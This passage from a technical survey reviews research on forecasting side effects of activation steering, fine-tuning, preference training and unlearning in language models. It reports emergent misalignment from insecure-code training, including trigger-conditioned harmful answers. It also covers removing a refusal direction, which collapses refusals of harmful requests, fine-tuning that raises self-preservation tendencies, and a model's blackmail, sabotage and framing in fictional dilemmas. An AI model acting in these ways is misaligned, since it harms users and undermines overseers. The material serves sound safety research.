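where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the results on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. An improvement counts as much as a loss. Reasoning hardly changed, with average side effects below 2%, while social behaviours, such as agreeing uncritically with the user, worsened by as much as 76%.

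The side effects also depended on the model and the method. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to invent fewer facts, one method also made it contradict the supplied text less often, and another made it do so more often. A forecast based only on what the steered behaviour and the affected one mean can't account for such differences.

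They also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. Similarity between inputs matters again here because it determines which prompts are steered. Conditional steering usually reduced side effects compared with steering every prompt. It worked less well for bias, where it steered too many prompts because the test questions resembled ordinary requests.

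SteerScope, a broader benchmark, covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* to make two Gemma-2 models express up to 500 concepts. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Any activation-changing method that elicited a concept more strongly than a prompting baseline also caused more side effects overall. Weak steering sometimes improved abilities outside the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. This fits the first-order formula, in which reversing $v$ reverses every effect.

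The gradient $g_j(x)$ depends on the prompt, so the same vector can do more damage on some inputs than on others. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a difference of average activations lowered the relevance of answers by 0.27 points out of 2 in English, but by an average of 0.61 in four other languages. The answers expressed the target concept equally well in both cases. Relevance fell further outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared. A developer who measures side effects on one kind of prompt may therefore underestimate them on another. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) similarly distinguishes checking that a steered model still refuses harmful requests from checking that it remains safe under adversarial prompts.

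Fine-tuning can also change which outputs a vector affects. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models against social bias. This suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, a side effect that aggregate scores concealed. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours become entangled. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that a forecast made for a pretrained model may not hold after fine-tuning.

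### Cosines between steering vectors

There is little evidence on how well these side effects can be forecast. The benchmarks measure them after steering, and the most direct test of a forecast comes from one study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) examined 67 behaviours, such as giving examples, showing empathy and refusing risky requests, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built each steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept only the vectors that changed their target behaviour as intended, which left 47 to 52 per model. They then applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and another language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

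Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance. Steering tended to make responses either more elaborate or more terse, and many other behaviours changed with it.

For behaviours held out of the fit, the cosine between two steering vectors explained only 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in these effects in the three models. Ong and colleagues also tried adjusted versions of the cosine. Even the best version for each model explained no more than 23%, and they could identify it only after measuring the side effects.

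Part of the reason is that side effects can be asymmetric. Among pairs in which each vector significantly affected the other's behaviour, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same in both directions, so it must get the sign of one effect wrong in each such pair. But the signs agreed in the remaining pairs, so a symmetric measure could have done much better than the cosine did. A more likely cause of most of the error is that these vectors capture how activations differ between two kinds of prompt, while later layers may respond to other directions.

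Some developers check whether a steering vector is safe by measuring its cosine similarity with the refusal vector. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured change in refusals in any of the models they tested, so a low similarity is not evidence that steering will leave refusals intact.

### Estimating the sensitivity

Ong and colleagues' own forecaster learns from ordinary responses, without any steering. They record the activations at the layer where they would add the vector and at a layer four or five steps later. They then fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones and, for each behaviour $j$, a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts its score from the later activations. The forecast for steering vector $v_i$ is

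$$\langle W v_i,\; r_j\rangle = (W^{\top} r_j)\cdot v_i$$

so $W^{\top} r_j$ takes the place of the gradient $g_j$. Fitting the forecaster takes at most 2,039 responses per model, while measuring all the side effects took about 128,000.

The table shows the average rank correlation between forecast and measured effects for vectors held out from the forecaster's training data. It covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes reliably detected. Whitening rescales the directions of activation space so that none dominates, much as the matrix $C$ does in the ROME leak.

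| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without $W$ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with $W$ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect of other vectors on each behaviour | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
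| Upper limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The probe with $W$ gives the best forecast that requires no steered responses, but it is far from the upper limit. On all 67 behaviours, its correlations fall to 0.22–0.30, and a simpler method in the table does slightly better for each Gemma model. The probes seem to cause most of the error. Replacing $Wv_i$ with the actual shift in activations after steering clearly improved the forecast only for Gemma-3-12B, whereas refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the correlations to 0.65–0.70.

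The probe with $W$ loses nearly all its advantage over the plain cosine when predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Ong and colleagues tested this on the tenth of effects that each method forecast to be largest. The probe got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, and the cosine in 66%, 75% and 67%. Their statistical test found no significant difference between the two methods. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time, so a large cosine, positive or negative, gives some information about the direction of a side effect. The probes' clearest advantage is that they also cover behaviours for which no steering vector works.

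Past averages predict the size of an effect better than either method. When a forecaster used past averages to pick five behaviours to check for each vector, 42% to 54% of the picks were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% of picks based on the probes. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering vector, just as some documents are fragile whatever the model learns.

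The most accurate forecast in the table uses cosine similarity to find the already measured vector closest to the new one, and predicts that the new vector will have the same side effects. As in Jin and Ren's fine-tuning study, similarity between two edits is more useful for forecasting than similarity between an edit and what it might damage. However, only a developer with a record of past edits can use it.

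All these results depend on the model that scored the responses. One of the researchers also rated 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and agreement between the researcher and the model reached the level set in advance for only four.

### Forecasting total damage

A developer may also want to know how much damage a vector does overall. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, estimate this as

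$$(h' - h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(h' - h)$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after steering, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^{\top}$ over ordinary text. A shift counts for more along directions in which activations are usually large. In Qwen2.5-14B, the estimate's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 across six benchmarks. But stronger steering increases the estimate and usually lowers accuracy as well, so a simple measure of strength might have done nearly as well.

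Ong and colleagues ranked steering vectors by the length of $Wv$ and measured how well the ranking correlated with total side effects. When they adjusted for steering strength, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.27 in one model, from 0.79 to 0.60 in another, and from 0.65 to 0.56 in the third. They regard the adjusted figures as a lower bound, because they had chosen weaker settings for the more disruptive vectors. Both sets of correlations are with total side effects, so they can't be used to predict which behaviours will change.

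### Nearly perpendicular vectors with the same effect

Two steering vectors can cause the same misbehaviour even if their cosine similarity is close to zero. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes two such vectors in Qwen2.5-14B, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Both produce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can result from training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples. The first vector is the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned responses. Adding it to the middle layers of the ordinary chat model caused up to 50% of its responses to be misaligned. The second comes from fine-tuning a LoRA adapter so small that it can only add one fixed direction, in varying amounts, at a single layer.

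The researchers propose two explanations. One is that both vectors contain the same harmful direction, along with a lot of irrelevant noise. Removing the first vector's direction from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, even though the cosine of 0.04 between the vectors means that this direction makes up only 0.04², or 0.16%, of the adapter vector's squared length. Removing the same direction from all the model's activations at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. The vectors therefore share something relevant, but the shared part accounts for only some of the adapter's effect.

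The other explanation is that different directions at one layer lead to similar changes in later layers. The changes the two vectors caused in later layers reached a cosine of 0.42, well above the level for random vectors. The researchers attribute this to non-linearities, but a linear layer could also have this effect. For example, the vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of 0.04. If the next layer shrinks the last two coordinates to a quarter of their size, the cosine rises to 0.39. In that case, the second explanation would amount to the first, with later layers filtering out the noise.

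Vectors with a high cosine can also have different effects. In the same study, separate vectors for sexist, medical and financial misalignment had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment vector, but every misaligned response produced with the sexism vector was sexist.

Venkatesh and Kurapath give a general reason why very different vectors can act alike. If $J_\ell(x)v_0 = 0$, adding $v_0$ to a steering vector has no first-order effect on the output, however much it changes the vector's direction. They also compared two standard ways of making a steering vector, for five traits in two models. The two vectors for each trait had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects on the target trait always differed little. The effects would also differ little if both vectors were weak, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the misalignment example, where both vectors clearly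 cause the behaviour.

Making vectors perpendicular can worsen side effects, although it should prevent them if overlap between the vectors is the cause. In the example of politeness and formality, removing the politeness direction from the formality vector leaves (0, 0.8), which lowers politeness by 0.8 per unit of strength instead of 0.2. Experiments with real models have had mixed results. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making vectors perpendicular before combining them but reports that interference remains. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the vectors for different personality traits to be perpendicular made steering much less effective.

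### Unlearning with a concept direction

A steering vector can also serve as a training target, which makes its side effects permanent. One family of unlearning methods trains a model to shift its activations on the forget set towards a chosen vector, usually a random one. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used vectors for concepts such as truthfulness or refusal instead. If $h$ is the original activation and $\lambda$ the concept vector, with length 1, they train the model to produce either

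$$h + c\lambda \qquad\text{or}\qquad h - c\,\langle h, \lambda\rangle\,\lambda$$

on the forget set, where $c$ sets the strength. The first adds the concept and the second removes it. On the retain set, which consists of Wikipedia text, the activations should stay the same.

The forget sets covered hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but the side effects extended to unrelated prompts. After Dang and colleagues added a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused all the harmless instructions in their test, up from 4%. Removing the refusal direction instead reduced its refusal rate on harmful instructions from 98% to 2%. Random vectors had almost no effect on either rate. Comparing these instructions with the forget set would probably not have predicted the changes, whereas the choice of vector predicted which behaviour would change and in which direction.

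It was less useful for predicting what else would change. The table shows Zephyr-7B's percent accuracy on four simple tasks after unlearning, when the prompt doesn't explain the task.

| Vector added | Antonyms | Past tense | Capital cities | Person's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6 | 2 | 25 | 13 |
| Random | 15 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Antonyms | 39 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Past tense | 1 | 27 | 2 | 11 |
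| Capital cities | 0 | 0 | 69 | 10 |
| Person's language | 4 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Each vector greatly improved its own task. Dang and colleagues describe the other tasks as unaffected, but the three vectors for other tasks cut accuracy on capital cities from 25% to between 1% and 8%. Dang and colleagues do not test whether the cosine similarity between two task vectors predicts such losses.

A random vector can also do severe damage, even though it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given concept vector. Dang and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, in 4,096 dimensions (the width of Mistral-7B), the cosine between the two has at least a 98.8% chance of being between -0.05 and 0.05. After one run of unlearning with a random vector, Mistral-7B's accuracy at recognising positive sentences fell from 90% to 6%, because 93% of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative".

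## Cases where the damage was a surprise

The experiments described so far tested forecasts. Researchers discovered some of the best-known side effects outside such tests, when they edited a model for another purpose and found damage that nobody had predicted. These cases show what a forecaster would have to catch. They can't establish how common such damage is, because researchers are more likely to write up an edit when its side effects are striking.

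### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on code with security flaws. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about boredom. If the training code was insecure only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, the models gave such answers only when the trigger was present.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that this emergent misalignment is uneven. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code and asked it eight questions in three formats. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (totally harmless). Before training, the average score was at least 97 for every question. The table gives some of the averages after training.

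| Question about | Plain text | JSON | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 80 | 97 | 74 |
| Making a wish | 78 | 92 | 92 |
| Boredom | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Being fed up with a husband | 94 | 98 | 82 |
| Guests for a dinner party | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| All eight questions | 91 | 97 | 91 |

Scores for the same question varied widely, and the question with the lowest average had a standard deviation of 37 points. The model probably gave mostly harmless answers and occasionally a very harmful one. The JSON versions were affected least, even though JSON looks more like code than plain English does, so surface resemblance to the training data doesn't explain which questions were affected.

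### Does overlap between prompts predict the change?

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether similarity inside the model could explain the unevenness. They suspected that an evaluation prompt changes in the same way as the training prompts if the original model represents them in overlapping parts of its activation space. To measure this, they recorded the activations for each training prompt, without the response, and found the 128 directions along which these varied most. The overlap of an evaluation prompt with activation $a$ is

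$$\frac{\lVert P(a-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation of the training prompts and $P$ projects onto the 128 directions. A value of 1 means that the prompt lies entirely within the space the training prompts occupy. Unlike a comparison of averages, this also works for a varied training set.

The study measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each prompt's activations. It then tried to reconstruct each evaluation prompt's shift from the main directions of the training prompts' shifts, and computed the cosine between the reconstructed and actual shifts. The experiment covered fine-tuning on risky financial advice in two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, and on insecure code in one of them. The evaluation prompts were either 320 questions about harmful topics or 1,414 ordinary user questions.

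The table shows the share of the variance in these cosines that the overlap explained, based on a fitted curve that rises and then levels off. The last column gives the same measure for random directions instead of those from the training prompts.

| Layer (of 64) | Activation used | Training-prompt directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Last token | 84% | 3% |
| 32 | Average over tokens | 25% | 9% |
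| 64 | Last token | 26% | 4% |
| 64 | Average over tokens | 18% | 1% |

At the last token in the middle layer, this relationship is much closer than for most forecasts in earlier sections. But it depends heavily on the layer and token, and a developer would have to know in advance which to use.

It also predicts only the direction in which a prompt's activations move, not how far. Some of the relationship may follow from geometry. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each activation $a$ by $Ma$, for some fixed matrix $M$. If an evaluation prompt's activation is a linear combination of training activations, its shift is the same combination of their shifts, whatever $M$ is. High overlap would then make the shift easy to reconstruct even if the training had taught the model something harmless. Random directions are also a lenient control, since ordinary prompts probably resemble one another more than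 they resemble random vectors. Directions from an unrelated set of prompts would be a stricter control.

Another of the paper's experiments shows why prompt overlap alone can't predict harm. Zhang and colleagues made two training sets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. Because the prompts were identical, both sets had the same prompt overlap with any evaluation question. Like an activation cosine, prompt overlap doesn't account for the answers the model is trained to give.

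Zhang and colleagues do not report whether overlap predicts how harmful an answer becomes. They forecast harmfulness separately, from the evaluation prompt's activations before the fine-tuning. The forecast explained 39% to 52% of the variance in scores after training on financial advice and 22% to 38% after training on insecure code. It uses no information about the training prompts, so it measures something like fragility. The researchers fitted it to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it isn't a pure pre-edit predictor. And because it predicts the final score rather than the drop, it may partly identify questions that already drew harmful answers before the fine-tuning.

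The amount of training matters too. In runs with different learning-rate schedules, the model generally became more harmful as its loss on the training data fell.

### Projecting the training data onto a trait

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as, in effect, steering vectors for character traits, which a developer can extract automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, found that the vectors can also predict the effects of fine-tuning from the training responses. The further the training data project onto a trait's vector, the more the trait shifts.

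This kind of forecast could in principle distinguish the popular chemistry answers from the unpopular ones, which prompt overlap cannot do. It also needs only the original model and the data. But the developer has to choose which traits to check, and a surprise is often a trait nobody thought of. A single vector can also miss part of a trait, since two nearly perpendicular directions can both produce emergent misalignment. And the projection gives one number per trait, so it can't show which prompts will bring the trait out.

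### Twenty-four traits instead of one striking case

A systematic experiment gives a better idea of how typical the striking cases are. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and claiming to be sentient, and measured the effect on all the others. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Each fine-tuning run used only 50 example responses.

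That makes 552 ordered pairs of traits per model, and some of the effects were alarming. Training a model to claim sentience raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations, averaged over the three models. Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. But across all methods, the average effect on other traits was typically about a quarter of the effect on the intended one.

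Hunter and colleagues compared many ways of forecasting these side effects. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects of fine-tuning.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
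| Best predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on "nothing in particular" | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction (B on A for A on B) | 0.18 |

The third row is another case of fragility, because it doesn't depend on which trait the developer is training. It does as well as prompting the model for the specific trait, but prompting requires no training, so a developer can try it before making the edit.

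The last row is a rough test of the symmetry that first-order theory predicts, and the two effects were only weakly related. The theory doesn't strictly require symmetry here, because traits aren't single training examples and the scores compare a model's answers, not its loss. With reinforcement learning, the same forecast reached 0.56.

Much of the fragility in Qwen3.5-9B seems to come from fine-tuning undoing earlier training. Across the 24 traits, the average side effect correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat models. The base model is a weaker predictor for individual questions. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between how harmless a pretrained model's answers were and how harmless the misaligned model's were.

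None of the forecasts in the table uses similarity between the model's representations. Hunter and colleagues did compare activations in an earlier version of the experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on each of 24 traits and measured how each run shifted the activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between the shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that were opposites in behaviour. Much of this came from a shift that all the runs shared, but after they removed it, opposite traits were still no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. The shifts were measured after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't test persona vectors or any other predictor computed before an edit. It is, however, a reason not to assume that relationships between behaviours will appear as angles between activation vectors.

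### Preference training that lowers the preferred answer

A similarity measure worked best for likelihood displacement, which occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. It widens the gap between their log-probabilities, and the gap can widen even if both answers become less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer much less likely, even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings of "yes"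 replaced it.

The output vectors of tokens explain how using DPO to train a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" the most likely answer. Suppose each token's output vector has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, so that "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). If training changes only the model's final hidden state, DPO moves it in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (0.5, −1). Each token's logit changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with this direction, which is 0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1.75 for "Never", so the logit of "Yes" rises while the other two fall.

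| Token | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Yes | +0.5 |
| No | −0.5 |
| Never | −1.75 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the developer intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Because "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, the difference between them mostly reflects other things, and here it points slightly towards agreement.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They generated two answers to each request and used DPO to favor refusals. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT. Results on new requests were similar.

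To find the training pairs responsible, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score from a simplified model of training. Let $p$ be the sum of the final hidden states that the model produces over the preferred answer, and $d$ the sum over the other answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = p\cdot d - \lVert p\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the preferred answer should lose more probability. Because of the second term, the score can rank vectors differently than cosine similarity does. If $p = (2, 0)$, the vector $d = (1, 0)$ has a cosine of 1 with it but a CHES score of −2, while $d = (4, 3)$ has a cosine of 0.8 but a score of 4. Training raises the preferred answer's probability through its own hidden states and lowers it through those of the other answer, so the score has to compare the two effects.

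Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on general preference data. They chose five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest to the highest scores, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each. In every model they tested on the UltraFeedback dataset, ranking the groups by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by lost probability. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the answers and the inner product of their last hidden states, failed to pick out the harmful pairs. Computing the score takes only one forward pass over the data. However, a perfect ranking of five groups doesn't show how well the score ranks individual pairs.

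The researchers then used CHES scores to repair the safety training. Because the scores tend to be higher when the dispreferred answer is longer, they adjusted them for length, then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The models refused more unsafe requests than before training, which can't be due to having less data alone. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back, so the method requires discarding most of the dataset.

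High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers. The researchers had already labelled every answer as one or the other, so an obvious baseline for the score would be to keep only the mixed pairs. CHES also compares two parts of the same training example, not the edit and something the developer wants to protect. It predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability, but not which answer will gain it. In the safety experiment, the answer that gained probability could be another polite refusal or harmful instructions.

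### Losses after unlearning that benchmarks miss

Unlearning can leave gaps in harmless knowledge even when a model does well on standard tests. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines such a gap, or "knowledge hole", as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer isn't in the forget set.

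They searched for holes in two ways. First, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If the forget set included instructions for mixing an explosive, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to write questions that make the unlearned model fail. A judge model gave a reward of 10 for a valid question that produced gibberish, less for one that produced a better answer, and nothing for an invalid question. Other rewards encouraged varied questions. They kept the questions that earned the full 10, then removed invalid ones, near-duplicates and those that overlapped with the forget set.

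The experiments covered four unlearning methods. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant replies, GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text, and NPOGD combines negative preference optimization (NPO) with ordinary training on the retain set. These three were used to remove 50 harmful examples from Mistral-7B. The fourth, RMU, disturbs the model's activations on the forget set and was used to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The table shows how often the unlearned models' answers received the lowest score, 1 out of 10, and how accuracy changed on MMLU.

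| Method | Keyword questions | Questions found by search | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

The original models received the lowest score on at most 1% of the same questions. But the third column can't be used to estimate how much the models forgot, because the search kept questions on which they had failed. The keyword questions are better evidence because the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned model, and the failure rates on them are still high. After RMU, Zephyr could not give a coherent answer to a general question about how virology relates to other sciences.

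Mistral's scores on TruthfulQA, another benchmark, even rose slightly after each of the three methods used on it. Ko and colleagues note that TruthfulQA was also the retain set for those runs, so the models had trained on its questions. Their scores on it are therefore weak evidence about what else they lost.

No one has tested whether a similarity score would have flagged these holes. It would probably have flagged many of the keyword questions, which share words with the forget set by design. But between 25% and 68% of those questions, depending on the method, did not get the lowest score, so a useful forecast would also have to identify which ones would fail. An easy first test would be to correlate each question's similarity to the forget set with the drop in its score. Ko and colleagues describe the questions found by search as broader and often unrelated to the forget set, which would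 make them harder to flag. For RMU, however, they report that these questions were close in meaning to the keyword ones. A test on the questions found by search would also need questions that the model still answers well, which the search discards.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar gaps in models that also process images. Its test questions mostly use generic patterns taken from responses in the forget set, so shared wording may matter here, as it does for questions with the same syntax. The paper also suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons could impair recognition of similar-looking tools or sports equipment, but leaves this for future work.

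The damage from unlearning was hard to repair even after it was found. When Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, its answers improved, but 10% or 90% of its responses to the harmful prompts became harmful again, depending on the training loss. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, but after each of three rounds, a new search found questions on which the model received the lowest score 87% to 95% of the time. They conclude that developers need to predict, before unlearning, which harmless knowledge is at risk.

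### Alignment training that spreads too little

A change can also spread less than the developer hopes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, although it had seemed the most direct solution.

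They then changed the responses by telling the model to consider its ethical obligations while generating the training data, and removed this instruction before training. They also tried a very different kind of data, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
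| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Ranking the datasets by how closely their prompts resemble the test would have given the wrong answer. The advice data, in which the assistant takes no actions, worked as well as 28 times as much data from dilemmas similar to the test. It also did better on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour in other situations. The models trained on the similar dilemmas improved on the test but not on the broader audits, so their test scores made them look safer than they were.

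The responses mattered more than the prompts. In a final step, Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, even though the prompts were the same. As with the chemistry answers, a score based on prompts alone would not have reflected this difference. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure similarity inside the model, so advice and action may share representations that the plain demonstrations failed to change.

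Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey says the interpretability team is now focusing on current safety work partly because of the need to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

How far training generalizes can also depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. A forecast based only on text embeddings of the alignment data would be the same for both models.

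## Does protecting similar items prevent the damage?

A similarity score can predict damage even when similarity isn't the cause. Items similar to the edit's target may be damaged because they share representations with it, or because they are fragile under any edit. To tell these apart, researchers can freeze what two tasks share, or protect the most similar items, and see whether the damage falls. But almost any protection reduces damage somewhat by holding the model closer to its original state, so the right comparison is with protecting the same number of random items. In Jin and Ren's experiments, replaying examples chosen by forecasts of forgetting reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones, but replaying examples chosen by gradient similarity did not.

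### Freezing what two tasks share

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, with two datasets per task. Training on one dataset and testing on a dataset for a different task gives 24 task pairs.

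To find the components behind each task, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component, such as an attention head, to another. The method compares an ordinary prompt $x$ with a corrupted copy $x'$ that hides the key information, such as the word "tedious" in a film review. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$S_{u \to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v} \mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big)\big]\Big|$$

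where $a_v$ is the activation at $v$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, in logits. This estimates how much the lead would change if the edge carried the corrupted signal. Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task and measured how many of them two tasks shared. They searched for these edges in fine-tuned models, so the overlap isn't strictly a pre-edit predictor.

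They report that more overlap went with a greater loss on the second task in every model, with a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small. But rank correlations calculated from their table of the 24 pairs are positive in only two models.

| Model | Rank correlation between overlap and loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.21 |

Even in Llama-3.2-1B, overlap explains little of the damage. Fine-tuning on sentiment cut performance on the other tasks by 53% to 99%, while no other kind of fine-tuning cut it by more than 30%. The average overlap was nearly the same in both groups, at 29% and 28%. Training on Yelp reviews reduced the translation score on one dataset by 83%, but training on that translation dataset reduced the Yelp score by only 6%. Training on one question-answering dataset roughly tripled the model's score on the other,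 with an overlap of 31%. As in Hiratani's theory, shared components can help or harm, depending on whether the tasks need the same outputs from them.

Li and colleagues then froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest of the model, but only for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, the two models in which the correlation holds up. The table shows how much higher the second task's score was than after ordinary fine-tuning.

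| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Translation | 46% | 84% |
| Sentiment | Question answering | 42% | 84% |
| Sentiment | Translation | 8% | 78% |
| Translation | Question answering | 4% | 44% |
| Translation | Sentiment | – | 2% |

Freezing helped in all nine cases, but these gains are percentages of the score left after ordinary fine-tuning, not of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment left Llama-3.2-1B with at most 17% of its original translation score, so a gain of 8% recovers less than 2% of the loss. In Qwen2-0.5B, training on question answering cut translation scores by 31% to 42%. A gain of 84% would lift the score above the original model's, which preventing damage can't explain on its own.

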